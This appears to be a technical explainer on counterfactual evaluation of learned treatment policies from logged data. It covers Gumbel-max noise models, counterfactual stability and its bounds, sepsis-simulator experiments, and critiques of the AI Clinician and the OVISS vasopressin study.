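$$\frac{p'_i}{p_i}\ge\frac{p'_j}{p_j}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad P(Y'=j\mid Y=i)=0.$$

The outcome can change from $i$ to $j$ only if the new action multiplies the probability of $j$ by a larger factor than that of $i$. The Gumbel-max model has this property because the noise stays the same, so $j$ can overtake $i$ only if its log-probability rises by more. *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (2021) gives the intuition that an outcome should change only if there is a reason for it to change. In the example, a referral multiplies the probability of staying well by 1, of a clinic visit by 1.2 and of hospital by 0.6. Patients who needed a clinic visit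 would therefore still need one after a referral, because 1.2 is the largest factor.

Other ways of generating the same probabilities can violate stability. Suppose four outcomes have probabilities of 25%, 25%, 30% and 20% under the logged action and 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% under the new one, and the second outcome happened. A simple noise model gives each outcome a segment as long as its probability, lays the segments end to end from 0 to 1, and uses one random point to select the outcome. Since the second outcome happened, the point lay between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the new action, that range is the third outcome's segment, so the reconstruction switches to the third outcome, even though the new action made it less likely and left the second outcome's probability unchanged. If the fourth outcome comes before the third on the line, the reconstruction switches to the fourth instead. Both orderings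 fit all possible data equally well. Stability rules out the switch to the third outcome but allows the switch to the fourth, whose probability rose.

Oberst and Sontag prove that when there are only two outcomes, stability implies monotonicity, an assumption long used in epidemiology. Under monotonicity, an action that lowers the average risk of a harm never causes it in anyone who would otherwise have escaped it. This is noise model A, under which the renewal patient had a 40% chance of avoiding hospital. With three or more outcomes, stability excludes some answers but does not determine a single one. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) calculates bounds across noise models instead of choosing one.

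Stability makes harmful changes rare by construction, which is a problem in an audit of harm. In the table, nobody who stayed well after a renewal would have gone to hospital after a referral, but this result comes from the assumption, not the logs. The earlier figures for the 40,000 patients with an old blood test illustrate the problem. If the auditor's model treats these patients alike and records only whether they went to hospital, stability implies that the switch puts nobody in hospital who would have stayed out. If the model also separates patients by whether they live near a clinic, stability implies that the switch harms 100 remote patients. Before relying on stability, an auditor should therefore include in the model every recorded fact that might make the new action worse for some people.

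### When the path leaves the log behind

By step 5 of a longer episode, the reconstructed patient may be in a different condition from the real one. The auditor then combines the noise inferred from step 5 of the log with the transition probabilities for the reconstructed condition and the new policy's action. If the new policy is random, the auditor can draw its actions using fresh random numbers, because Buesing and colleagues prove that mixing inferred and fresh noise still gives the right average when the model is correct.

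The log may contribute less as the reconstructed path diverges further from the logged one. In a Gumbel-max model, each possible next condition has its own random number, and a logged step gives information only about the numbers for conditions that could have followed it. *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemi, Lally and colleagues, 2024) proves that if none of those conditions could come next on the reconstructed path, the inferred noise makes no difference. The result for that step is then an ordinary simulation of any patient in the same condition, although it still appears to describe this particular patient.

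Kazemi and colleagues require every path to stay within a set number of steps of a point where the log is informative again. On the sepsis simulator from Oberst and Sontag, they examined one patient who died and another who neither died nor went home. For the second patient, a limit of three steps was enough for the best achievable result. For the patient who died, improvement required a much looser limit, because the first few treatments largely decide whether someone survives and changing them leads far from the log. The reconstruction may therefore be least informative about the individual in the deaths an auditor most wants to explain. The auditor can check for this by listing the conditions that could come next on each path at each step and seeing whether the lists overlap.

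The same problem can affect searches for the decisions that mattered. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez, 2021) uses the Gumbel-max model to find the best alternative sequence that changes at most a fixed number of actions, and tests the method on synthetic data and records of cognitive behavioural therapy. For a harmed patient, such a search could point to one renewal out of several as the decision to review. But even a single early change can lead the rest of the path into states the log doesn't cover.

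### A sepsis policy that looked better than it was

The sepsis simulator follows four vital signs: heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose. At each step the policy can switch antibiotics, blood-pressure drugs (vasopressors) and mechanical ventilation on or off, giving eight possible actions. A patient dies if at least three vital signs are out of range, and goes home once all four are normal and all treatment has stopped. One patient in five has diabetes, which makes glucose fluctuate more. The score is 1 for going home, −1 for death and 0 if neither happens within 20 steps.

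Oberst and Sontag built the logged policy with full knowledge of the simulator, including which patients had diabetes, and made it take a random alternative action 5% of the time. They recorded 1,000 patients and deleted glucose and diabetes from the records. They then built a model by counting how often each condition followed each action in the remaining data, and calculated the best policy under that model. They assumed that any action missing from the records would kill the patient, so the new policy never chose one. It therefore passed a simple coverage check, at least on the variables left in the records.

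On these records, weighted importance sampling, simulation in the learned model and the average of five reconstructions per patient all wrongly favoured the new policy. Oberst and Sontag then repeated the experiment 100 times with new patients, leaving out the counterfactual average, and did the same without hiding anything. The mean scores were:

| | Glucose and diabetes hidden | Nothing hidden |
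|---|---|---|
| Logged policy | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| New policy, weighted importance sampling on the same records | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| New policy, weighted importance sampling on 1,000 other patients | 0.32 | −0.04 |
| New policy, simulation in the learned model | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| New policy, true score | −0.27 | −0.19 |

The right-hand column shows that the missing variables were only part of the problem. With nothing hidden, the model had to distinguish 1,440 conditions instead of 144, each with eight actions. The 1,000 patients supply at most 20,000 steps to learn from, which is fewer than two on average for each combination of condition and action. The policy also scored lower on other patients, which suggests that evaluating it on the records that produced it inflated its score. Even the lower scores were of little use, because with the variables hidden, 95% of them fell between −0.92 and 0.99,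 almost the whole scale. Oberst and Sontag say they cannot tell how much each cause contributed.

The counterfactual average used the same learned transitions as the simulation, so it was not an independent check. These transitions were wrong, whereas the reconstructions in the Sokoban experiment used the true rules.

### What the chart showed

Individual reconstructions were more useful. Oberst and Sontag sorted the 1,000 patients into nine groups by actual outcome (death, discharge or neither) and by the most common outcome across each patient's five reconstructions. The group to review was the 10% whose deaths were avoidable according to the model. This claim was worth checking because a hospital would want to know if it had lost one patient in ten to avoidable errors, and checking it meant reviewing 100 charts instead of 1,000.

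In the chart they present, the policies first choose different treatments at step 2. All five reconstructions end in a quick discharge, but the real patient died. The new policy would have stopped treatment even though the chart shows dangerously low glucose at several steps. The model still predicted a discharge because glucose in the records was usually normal when the other three signs were. The logged policy could also use glucose to decide when to stop, which probably made stopping look even safer. This is unmeasured confounding, like the unlogged phone call in the renewal example.

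The glucose reading was only in the chart, so a reviewer who saw only the model's variables would have had little reason to object. *Counterfactual policy introspection using structural causal models* (Oberst, 2019) describes reconstructed trajectories as a model's implicit beliefs about what would have happened, and says they are especially useful when experts can compare them with information the model lacks. For the renewal agent, that information could come from a clinician's notes, pharmacy records or a call to the patient. If nobody had measured glucose, reviewing the charts would probably not have revealed the error.

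Choosing the patients with the largest predicted improvement for review tends to collect the model's worst mistakes. This helps reviewers find faults, but it makes those patients a poor sample for estimating how many deaths were avoidable. An auditor of harm should also review patients who did well in the log but badly in the reconstruction, although the stability assumption may keep that group too small.

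Five reconstructions per patient are also too few to judge individual cases, and Oberst and Sontag used that number only for illustration. Among patients with a 40% chance of escape under the model, 32% will show an escape in at least three of the five reconstructions, and an auditor would wrongly list them as people the new policy would most likely have saved. A few hundred reconstructions per patient would prevent most of these errors.

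Reviewers can find some faults without any noise model. In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) compared patients' charts with ordinary simulations from the same starting condition and found errors in a policy learned from real patients. They consider this simpler because it needs no extra causal assumptions. But an ordinary simulation doesn't use the patient's later course to infer which chance factors affected the outcome, so it can differ from the chart even while both policies choose the same treatment. Reviewers then have to work out whether a difference in outcome comes from the policy or from chance.

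## How the assumed noise model changes the answer

The Gumbel-max model is one of many noise models that fit the same data, and the choice between them can reverse the conclusion about what would have happened to a single patient under a different action. In the four-outcome example from Oberst and Sontag, suppose the second outcome is another day in hospital, the third is going home and the fourth is death. The patient spent another day in hospital. The new action makes death more likely and going home less likely, and leaves the chance of another day in hospital unchanged.

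| Noise model | Another day in hospital | Goes home | Dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random number, outcomes in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| One random number, outcomes in the order 1, 2, 4, 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Gumbel-max | 77% | 0% | 23% |
| All models with counterfactual stability | 0% to 100% | 0% | 0% to 100% |

All of these models fit the same data, and even requiring stability does not narrow the chance of death at all. Oberst and Sontag did not know whether any stable model other than Gumbel-max could reproduce every possible set of probabilities. *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent State Models* (2022) calculated the lowest and highest answers that stability allows and found that they differ, so Gumbel-max is not the only stable model.

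### A 2% risk and a 1% risk

With two outcomes the range is easy to work out. The old renewal agent sends 2,000 of 100,000 patients to hospital and the alternative would send 1,000. As before, $n$ is the number of people whom the switch would newly harm. Of the 2,000 patients harmed in the logs, $1{,}000+n$ would have escaped, so the chance that a logged harm would have been avoided is

$$P(Y_A=0\mid Y_L=1)=\frac{1{,}000+n}{2{,}000}.$$

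The alternative harms only 1,000 people in all, so $n$ lies between 0 and 1,000, and the chance lies between 50% and 100%. For any two risks $p$ (logged) and $p'$ (alternative), the same reasoning gives

$$\max\Big\{0,\;1-\frac{p'}{p}\Big\}\;\le\;P(Y_A=0\mid Y_L=1)\;\le\;\min\Big\{1,\;\frac{1-p'}{p}\Big\}.$$

Counterfactual stability selects 50%, because with only two outcomes it implies that the safer policy newly harms nobody, which makes $n$ zero.

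Other assumptions about chance give other answers:

| How chance works under the two policies | Chance that the harm would have been avoided |
|---|---|
| The same random number decides both outcomes | 50% |
| Gumbel-max | 50% |
| Separate random numbers decide each outcome | 99% |
| The unluckiest patients under one policy are the luckiest under the other | 100% |

The 99% figure can mislead auditors. An auditor who only simulates the alternative policy from this patient's record before the renewal will find a 1% risk and may report that she would almost certainly have been fine. That conclusion assumes her hospital stay is no evidence of how she would have done under the alternative policy. *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent State Models* also compared shared and independent random numbers, and the two answers roughly spanned the possible range.

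The choice of noise model matters in civil courts, where a claim must be "more likely than not" true. Stability gives exactly 50%, which just fails this standard, while any noise model with a positive $n$ meets it. If the alternative had more than halved the risk, the lower end of the range would be above 50% and the claim would meet the standard under every noise model. When the alternative is the safer policy, stability always gives the lowest possible figure, so assuming it favours an operator defending the old policy.

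The 2% and 1% are also averages over very different patients. Splitting the renewal logs by blood test and distance from a clinic, and leaving aside the few people whom the old agent had already referred, gives these ranges:

| Patients | Harmed in the logs | Would have escaped |
|---|---|---|
| Recent blood test | 600 | 0 |
| Old blood test, clinic nearby | 1,350 | 1,100 to 1,350 (81% to 100%) |
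| Old blood test, no clinic nearby | 50 | 0 to 50 (0% to 100%) |
| All | 2,000 | 1,100 to 1,400 (55% to 70%) |

A harmed patient with a recent test has no case, because both policies would have renewed her prescription. A patient with an old test and a clinic nearby has a strong case whichever noise model is right. The remote patients are the only ones whose case depends entirely on the noise model.

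### Where the noise models agree

The average harm is the same under every noise model that reproduces the true transition probabilities, as the split over logged episodes showed. Two auditors with different noise models will therefore agree on the net number of hospital stays the switch prevents, but may disagree about which patients the old agent failed.

The agreement covers only averages over all episodes. An operator could truthfully say that a new policy prevents a net 1,000 hospital stays. But the claim that it "would have saved 2,000 of our patients" leaves out anyone newly harmed, and the 2,000 figure depends on the assumed noise model.

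### Bounds for many outcomes

*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) calculates the range of answers for environments with many states and actions. The earlier example, with two actions and two outcomes, had four kinds of patient, one for each way of responding to the two actions. In general, there is one kind for every complete list of what would happen after each action in each state. A grid of 16 squares with four possible moves has $16^{64}$ kinds, or about $10^{77}$.

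To find the extreme answers, one could search over every way of dividing probability among these kinds that reproduces the known transition probabilities. This is a linear programme, but far too large to solve directly. Lally and colleagues prove that the solution reduces to short formulas. Suppose that the logged outcome had probability $p$ and that outcome $j$ has probability $p'_j$ after a different action. Without further assumptions, the probability $\tilde P_j$ that this episode would have ended in $j$ satisfies

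$$\max\Big\{0,\;\frac{p'_j-(1-p)}{p}\Big\}\;\le\;\tilde P_j\;\le\;\min\Big\{1,\;\frac{p'_j}{p}\Big\}.$$

The upper limit is reached when all the chance events that lead to $j$ fall inside the share $p$ that fits the log, and the lower limit when as many as possible fall outside it, where there is room for only $1-p$. With the 2% and 1% rates, the formula gives a range of 0% to 50% for the share of harmed patients who would also have been harmed under the alternative, which is equivalent to the earlier range.

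The noise model matters most for rare harms that nothing in the record predicted, and hardly at all when the record explains most of what happened. For example, if a patient's record showed failing kidneys, so that her risk of a hospital stay was 80% after a renewal and 5% after a referral, the formula would put the chance that a referral would have prevented the stay between 94% and 100%.

### Counterfactual monotonicity and a case against Gumbel-max

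These ranges are often too wide to use. The earlier patient with three possible outcomes went to hospital after a renewal, when her risk of that was 10%, against 6% after a referral. Her chance of staying well after a referral could have been anything from 0% to 100%. Lally and colleagues narrow the range with two assumptions. One is counterfactual stability. The other, which they introduce, is counterfactual monotonicity:

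- The outcome that happened is at least as likely in the reconstruction as it would be for any patient in that state after that action.
- An outcome that could have happened but did not is at most as likely in the reconstruction as it would be for any such patient.

Despite the name, this differs from the monotonicity used in epidemiology, under which a safer action never harms anyone. For the patient who went to hospital, the assumptions give:

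| After a referral | Any noise model | Stability and counterfactual monotonicity | Gumbel-max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays well | 0% to 100% | 16% to 70% | 27% |
| Clinic visit | 0% to 100% | 0% to 24% | 13% |
| Hospital | 0% to 60% | 6% to 60% | 60% |

Gumbel-max gives the highest possible chance that she would have gone to hospital anyway. The range in the middle column is still wide because Lally and colleagues impose stability only on the outcome that this patient had. Oberst and Sontag's definition also covers the other patients, so nobody who stayed well or needed a clinic visit after a renewal would have gone to hospital after a referral. The 6% who go to hospital after a referral must then all come from the 10% who go after a renewal, which fixes her chance at 60%. Two auditors who both assume stability can therefore report quite different ranges, and should state which version they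 used.

Lally and colleagues argue against Gumbel-max with a small example. From state 0, the next state is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%, and the log shows a move to state 1. Suppose the agent had started from state 1 instead, where the next state is 0 with probability 40% and 2 with probability 60%. States 0 and 2 were equally likely in the logged step and neither occurred, so there seems to be no reason to shift probability from one to the other, and the probabilities should stay at 40% and 60%. Gumbel-max changes them to 35% and 65%.

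The change arises because both losing outcomes must have had totals below the winner's, which rules out the largest random numbers for them. An outcome with a lower probability needs a large random number to win, so this reduces its chance of winning more. Gumbel-max therefore has a side effect that few people would choose on purpose, though the difference here is only five percentage points and no data could show that the 35% is false.

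Counterfactual monotonicity can fail too. It fails for Balke and Pearl's Bob, who when angry does the opposite of what Ann does, because his absence when she is absent makes it certain that he would have come if she had. It can also fail in the renewal logs. Among the 40,000 patients with an old blood test, 1% would go to hospital after a referral, so monotonicity implies that the patients harmed after a renewal would have had at least a 1% risk after a referral. But 96% of the harmed patients live near a clinic, where the risk after a referral is only 0.7%. If the outcomes after a renewal and after a referral are unrelated apart from the effect of distance, the harmed patients' average risk after a referral is 0.8%. An auditor whose model omits distance from a clinic would then be wrong to assume monotonicity.

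### How wide the bounds are

Lally and colleagues measured the average width of their bounds on single transitions in the sepsis simulator and in a grid world, where an agent must reach a goal without entering a dangerous square. Moves go in the intended direction 90% of the time in one version of the grid and 40% of the time in the other. They averaged over 20 logged paths and left out transitions that the bounds show to be impossible.

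| Environment | No assumptions | Stability | Stability and monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world, 90% reliable moves | 0.100 | 0.098 | 0.082 |
| Grid world, 40% reliable moves | 0.646 | 0.638 | 0.552 |
| Sepsis | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.138 |

The assumptions reduce uncertainty much less than chance in the environment increases it. Lally and colleagues see the small reductions as a good sign, because the assumptions do not exclude too many noise models, but an auditor is still left with most of the uncertainty. The sepsis width of 0.138 is large for an outcome such as death, which may have a probability of only a few per cent, and uncertainty builds up over the steps of an episode.

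They then used the bounds to choose better actions for a logged episode. At every step, their method assumes the worst transition probabilities within the bounds and picks the action with the best result under that assumption. They compared these robust policies with ones planned under Gumbel-max on four logged sepsis episodes. In their version of the sepsis simulator, scores depend on how many vital signs are out of range and run from −1,000 for death to 1,000 for discharge. In two episodes, one that ended in death and one with slightly suboptimal treatment, the worst reconstructed path was better under the robust policy. In the other two, both policies kept to the logged actions.

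The robust policy would be expected to do better in a worst-case comparison because its method was designed for the worst case. Average results were mixed. In the grid with reliable moves, the two policies were nearly identical. For the sepsis patient who died, the Gumbel-max policy did better on average, but neither policy reliably improved on what had happened. For the patient with slightly suboptimal treatment, the robust policy did significantly better. It also took only about 11 minutes to prepare for a sepsis episode, compared with 49 for Gumbel-max, because its formulas require no sampling.

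### When the transition probabilities are estimates

All of this assumes that the auditor knows the true transition probabilities. In October 2026, Lally and colleagues extended the bounds to probabilities estimated from logs. They compute a confidence interval for each transition probability, with 90% confidence that every interval contains its true value. They then find the lowest and highest counterfactual answers that any probabilities within those intervals allow. The resulting bounds hold with at least 90% confidence.

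This changes the verdict from the renewal logs. The earlier estimate put the alternative's rate of hospital stays between 0.8% and 1.2%, and 100,000 episodes put the logged rate between about 1.9% and 2.1%. The chance that a logged harm would have been avoided could then be as low as 1 − 1.2/1.9, or 37%, instead of 50%, and it could still be as high as 100%.

To check the method, Lally and colleagues estimated the value of an optimal policy in the more reliable grid world from the logs of a worse one. The true value was 333. They calculated bounds for 100 logged episodes and averaged them:

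| Data used to estimate the transitions | Average lower bound | Average upper bound | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 paths | 183 | 398 | 215 |
| 100,000 paths | 228 | 392 | 164 |
| 1,000,000 paths | 241 | 389 | 148 |
| True probabilities | 249 | 387 | 138 |

The averaged intervals contained the true value every time. With 10,000 paths, limited data accounts for 77 of the 215 points of width. The other 138 would remain no matter how many paths the auditor collected.

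This is consistent with the rule that all noise models agree on the average, because the method looks for the worst case separately in each episode, and no single noise model is the worst for all of them. The same thing happens with the 2% and 1% rates, where a patient harmed in the logs has up to a 50% chance of harm under the alternative, and any other patient has up to a 1.02% chance. Adding up the worst cases gives 2,000 hospital stays with harm, and adding up the best cases gives none, although the answer is 1,000 under every noise model. An auditor who wants the average should estimate it directly, as in off-policy evaluation, and use these bounds only for questions about individual episodes.

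### How many decisions had to change

An auditor may want to know which decisions in a harmful episode mattered. Lally and colleagues define a minimal robust intervention as the policy that changes the fewest logged actions while guaranteeing an expected total score above a chosen threshold. The guarantee must hold for every noise model and set of transition probabilities within the bounds. Their algorithm keeps a count of the changes still allowed. It finds the highest worst-case expected score with no changes, then with one, then with two, and stops when the score reaches the threshold.

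The idea is close to an actual cause in philosophy, which is roughly a smallest set of actions whose change would have changed the outcome. Identifying an actual cause requires knowing the causal model and how the random factors turned out on that occasion. Lally and colleagues know neither, so they guarantee only the expected result, and a patient could still have had a bad outcome by chance after every recommended change.

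The answer also depends on what counts as a better outcome. In one grid-world episode, the agent ended up in a fire. Changing only its second action, so that it moved back towards the start, kept most of the reconstructed paths out of the fire, but none of them reached the goal. When allowed two changes, the method instead altered the action that had led into the fire, and more than 60% of the paths reached the goal. An auditor trying to identify the decision that caused the outcome would name a different one depending on whether the standard is avoiding disaster or doing the job well.

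Gumbel-max often gave too few changes, especially in the more reliable grid world and in an aircraft navigation task. The changes would have been enough if Gumbel-max were true, but they fell short of the threshold under at least one compatible noise model. In an audit of the renewal agent, this could lead someone to blame a single renewal when preventing the harm might have required changing two. The fastest version of the robust method can err in the other direction, because its slightly looser bounds may add unnecessary changes, although this made little difference in the tests. Neither method protects against unmeasured confounding, which Lally and colleagues leave for future work.

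### Other noise models and the defence of Gumbel-max

When data cannot determine the noise model, *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* proposes choosing one by a numerical criterion, such as the variance of the estimated effect of a change in action. It trains a flexible family of noise models, which includes Gumbel-max, to minimise that variance for the questions of interest. The trained models gave less variable estimates than fixed models did, even for questions outside the training set.

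Low variance makes an estimate steadier, but it is not evidence about how patients respond. In the renewal example, the switch changes the outcome for $1{,}000+2n$ people, and the variance of its effect is smallest when that number is smallest, so the criterion picks $n=0$. An auditor looking for new harms would then be assuming that the new policy harms nobody who was fine before.

The case for Gumbel-max is partly practical. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) defends it as simple, well understood, widely used and stable, a property the paper considers appealing, but accepts that other stable models exist. *Counterfactual Inference of Second Opinions* (2022) also uses Gumbel-max and describes stability as generally an axiom that researchers impose. A shared default makes audits easier to compare and removes the temptation to try several noise models and report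 the most flattering result, but wide use does not make the assumption more likely to be true.

Sharing the default also requires implementing it the same way. *TACC* (2026), which proposes noise models suited to different types of discrete outcome, notes that some classifiers produce raw scores that do not correspond directly to their final probabilities. Adding Gumbel noise to those scores, instead of to the log probabilities, gives a model that does not match the classifier's predictions. Unlike a wrong choice of noise model, this mistake is easy to detect, because the reconstructions will have the wrong average.

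Gumbel-max also has a theoretical defence. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* shows that it is the only possible model if each outcome has a fixed score plus its own independent noise, the outcome with the highest total occurs, and the probabilities have the usual softmax form, in which they are proportional to the exponentials of the scores. The defence therefore depends on whether outcomes really arise this way. Oberst and Sontag trace the mechanism to research on consumer choice, where it describes people picking the option they value most. Whether a patient's potassium rises to a dangerous level depends on her kidneys, her diet and her other medicines, and these can raise or lower the totals of several outcomes together. The assumption of independent noise would then be wrong, but recognising this requires knowledge of physiology, because the logs would look the same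 either way.

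## What reinforcement learning in healthcare has shown

Medicine has the longest record of judging learned policies from logs. Most of these studies estimate average outcomes, so they don't depend on a noise model, but they are still limited by poor coverage, small effective samples and causes missing from the records. Many concern sepsis, which doctors treat in widely varying ways, as Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues point out in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019). The records therefore contain many different treatments to compare.

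### The AI Clinician

The best-known example is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). It recommends doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors. Doctors use both to keep up a patient's blood pressure, but too much of either can do harm. The researchers trained the policy on 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions at 128 US hospitals. They simplified the records as follows:

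| Part of the model | Coding |
|---|---|
| Step | Four hours, for up to 72 hours |
| State | One of 750 groups of similar patients, based on 48 recorded variables |
| Action | One of 25 combinations of five fluid doses and five vasopressor doses |
| Score | 100 if the patient survives, −100 if the patient dies |

They counted how often each state followed each action, dropped transitions that occurred fewer than five times, and calculated the best policy for the resulting model. The grouping of patients depends partly on chance, so they repeated the process 500 times. They then scored the policies on a fifth of the Boston data that they had held back, and kept the one whose score had the highest 95% lower limit.

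In the test hospitals, weighted importance sampling gave this policy a median score of 84.5, against 56.9 for the doctors. A policy can score 84.5 only if about 8% of patients or fewer die, and 16.4% of these patients had died in hospital, so the estimate implied that the AI Clinician could halve the number of deaths. The policy recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. Komorowski and colleagues also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to the recommended ones.

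Testing in other hospitals guards against choosing a policy that merely fits chance patterns in the Boston records, a real danger when picking the best of 500. It does not correct biases that both sets of records share. The researchers also had to estimate the doctors' action probabilities. They repeated the evaluation with 500 different estimates, and in 66.4% of these evaluations the lower limit for the AI policy was above the upper limit for the doctors.

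### Twenty-five patients out of 3,855

A few months before the AI Clinician appeared, *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) showed how fragile such estimates can be. Three of the five researchers behind the AI Clinician also worked on this paper. The team learned a similar policy from the same Boston database, again with 750 states and 25 actions, and tested it on 3,855 patients. Only 25 patients had received the treatment the policy would have chosen at every step, so the others had a weight of zero in the estimate.

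Those 25 patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 steps instead of 13. A shorter stay gives the policy fewer chances to disagree with the doctors, so a full match is more likely. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients throughout.

The AI Clinician's test set was about 20 times larger, so at the same rate it would have contained around 500 matching patients. Komorowski and colleagues also avoided weights of zero by evaluating a version of the policy that takes the recommended action 99% of the time and some other action 1% of the time. The benefit is limited because, if the 1% is spread evenly over the 24 other actions, a single departure from the recommendation makes a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller than that of a similar patient with none.

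With so few matching patients, Gottesman and colleagues could not clearly distinguish the performance of their learned policy from that of the doctors' treatment, random treatment or no treatment. Simulation in a learned model gave steadier estimates, but they were implausibly high. Some reached 70 on the paper's scale, which discounts later outcomes heavily. The doctors scored about 30 on that scale, and a policy under which nobody died would score about 50 for stays of the usual length.

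The recommendations also depended on how the researchers grouped the patients. They sorted patients into 100 groups, learned a policy, and repeated this four times with a different random start for the grouping algorithm. On average, the new policies recommended the same treatment as the original only 26% of the time. With 200 groups, agreement with the original fell to 14%. Some disagreements may have been between neighbouring doses that work equally well. Even so, an auditor who has to compress a log into states should repeat the analysis with several groupings and report how much the results change.

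### Why giving no drugs seemed to save lives

The AI Clinician paper also scored a policy of never using fluids or vasopressors. In most of the 500 models, this policy scored higher than the doctors. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, took this as a sign of a fault in the model or the evaluation. Gottesman and colleagues had seen the same pattern in their own data and explained that patients who receive no drugs are less ill to begin with.

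An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose drugs make no difference to mildly ill patients but save half of the severely ill ones, and doctors hardly ever withhold them from the severely ill:

| | Mildly ill | Severely ill | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Patients who received no drugs | 420 | 6 | 426 |
| Death rate if everyone gets drugs | 10% | 50% | 22% |
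| Death rate if nobody gets drugs | 10% | 100% | 37% |

Of the 426 untreated patients, 48 (11%) die. An auditor whose records don't show severity would conclude that withholding drugs halves mortality, when it would actually raise mortality from 22% to 37%. If the records do show severity, importance sampling can correct the error by counting each of the six untreated, severely ill patients 50 times. But the log could have contained no such patients by chance. Weighted importance sampling would then rely only on mildly ill patients and estimate mortality without drugs at 10%.

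Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, who developed the AI Clinician, replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They agree that the estimate for the no-drug policy reflects only the healthiest patients. They argue that their own policy does not benefit from the same bias, because it would then mostly recommend no treatment, and it instead recommends more vasopressors than the doctors gave. This argument is incomplete because the recommendations came from the transition model and the estimator was used only to choose among the 500 candidates, so a bias in the estimator need not show up in the doses. The patients whose treatment matched the recommendations could still have been less ill than the rest.

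Komorowski and colleagues also defended the transition model by using it to simulate 2.5 million patients under the doctors' own policy. In the simulation, 22.47% of patients died, compared with 22.5% of the real ones. But a model built by counting transitions will reproduce the overall death rate in its own data almost automatically, even if its states leave out something important. The match is therefore little evidence that the model can predict what would happen under a different policy.

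Jeter and colleagues tried to recreate the AI Clinician with 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. They published the case of one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for hours while their version of the policy advised no treatment. The AI Clinician's developers replied that this was a different model trained on different patients, and that a single case proves little. They added that the patient's doctors had also tolerated very low blood pressure for more than ten hours, probably for reasons missing from the records. If so, the case shows that a policy can easily learn from decisions whose reasons nobody recorded.

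They also criticize the four-hour steps. Within four hours, a patient's blood pressure can collapse, a doctor can give a vasopressor, and the pressure can recover. The summary of that step may show normal average pressure and a vasopressor, so a policy could learn that patients with normal pressure need the drug. Komorowski and colleagues accept that four hours is coarse and describe it as a compromise with the available data.

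The original study did try to remove one hidden cause, doctors' decisions to stop treatment they consider futile. It excluded patients who had received vasopressors, were no longer receiving them when the recorded period ended, and died within 24 hours of that point. But because this rule depends on the outcome, patients whose vasopressors stopped in the same way but who survived stay in the data, which can make stopping the drug look safer than it was.

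### Dose gaps and deaths

Patients can appear to do best when their doses are close to the recommended ones even if the recommendations are random. Gottesman and colleagues showed this by plotting mortality against the gap between actual and recommended doses, a comparison that seems persuasive because it needs no importance weights. Their learned policy produced the expected U-shaped curve, with the lowest mortality where the gap was zero, but so did a policy that picked treatments at random and one that never gave any. For vasopressors, the three curves were indistinguishable.

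The no-treatment policy shows why, because its recommended dose is always zero. The gap is then the dose that the patient received, and sicker patients receive larger doses. The other policies gave similar curves because most of their possible doses were tiny compared with the largest ones that doctors used, so the gap was still close to the actual dose. In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues point out a further weakness in their own graph, which averages the gap over a patient's stay. Someone who received a litre too much fluid and later a litre too little therefore counts as a perfect match.

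An auditor of the renewal agent could make the same mistake by concluding that the new policy is better because patients did best when the old agent's decisions agreed with it. Both the old agent and the new policy renew for everyone with a recent blood test. If those patients are healthier, agreement will correlate with good outcomes whether or not the new policy is better.

Later policies learned from hospital records also tend to favour more treatment. In *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care*, doctors gave neither fluids nor vasopressors about 25% of the time, and every learned policy withheld both less often, whichever recorded variables it used. Policies learned from similar records can share the same bias, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

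### When to start vasopressin

Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) studied a narrower question in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*. In septic shock, a patient's blood pressure stays dangerously low even after fluids. Doctors first give the vasopressor norepinephrine and may then add a second one, vasopressin, but nobody knows the best time to start it. The study, known as OVISS, therefore has only two possible actions each hour, starting vasopressin or not starting it.

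The researchers derived a rule from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals. They tested it on 628 other patients from those hospitals and on 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States. Their reward combined survival with changes in blood pressure, norepinephrine dose and other signs of recovery, whereas the AI Clinician's depended on survival alone. In the 227 hospitals, the rule differed from the doctors' practice as follows:

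| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who receive vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median start after the onset of shock | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |

The rule's estimated advantage was 31 points under weighted importance sampling (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). This figure can't be converted into a number of lives saved, because the reward combines several outcomes. The researchers therefore also compared deaths directly, adjusting for recorded differences between patients. The odds of death were 19% lower when doctors' decisions agreed with the rule (confidence interval 9% to 27%).

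Both analyses rely on patients whose doctors happened to act as the rule would have. The rule would give vasopressin to 87% of patients, but doctors gave it to 31%, so at least 56% of patients received treatment the rule would not have chosen. The records also lacked the source of the infection and how soon doctors controlled it, both of which could affect treatment and survival.

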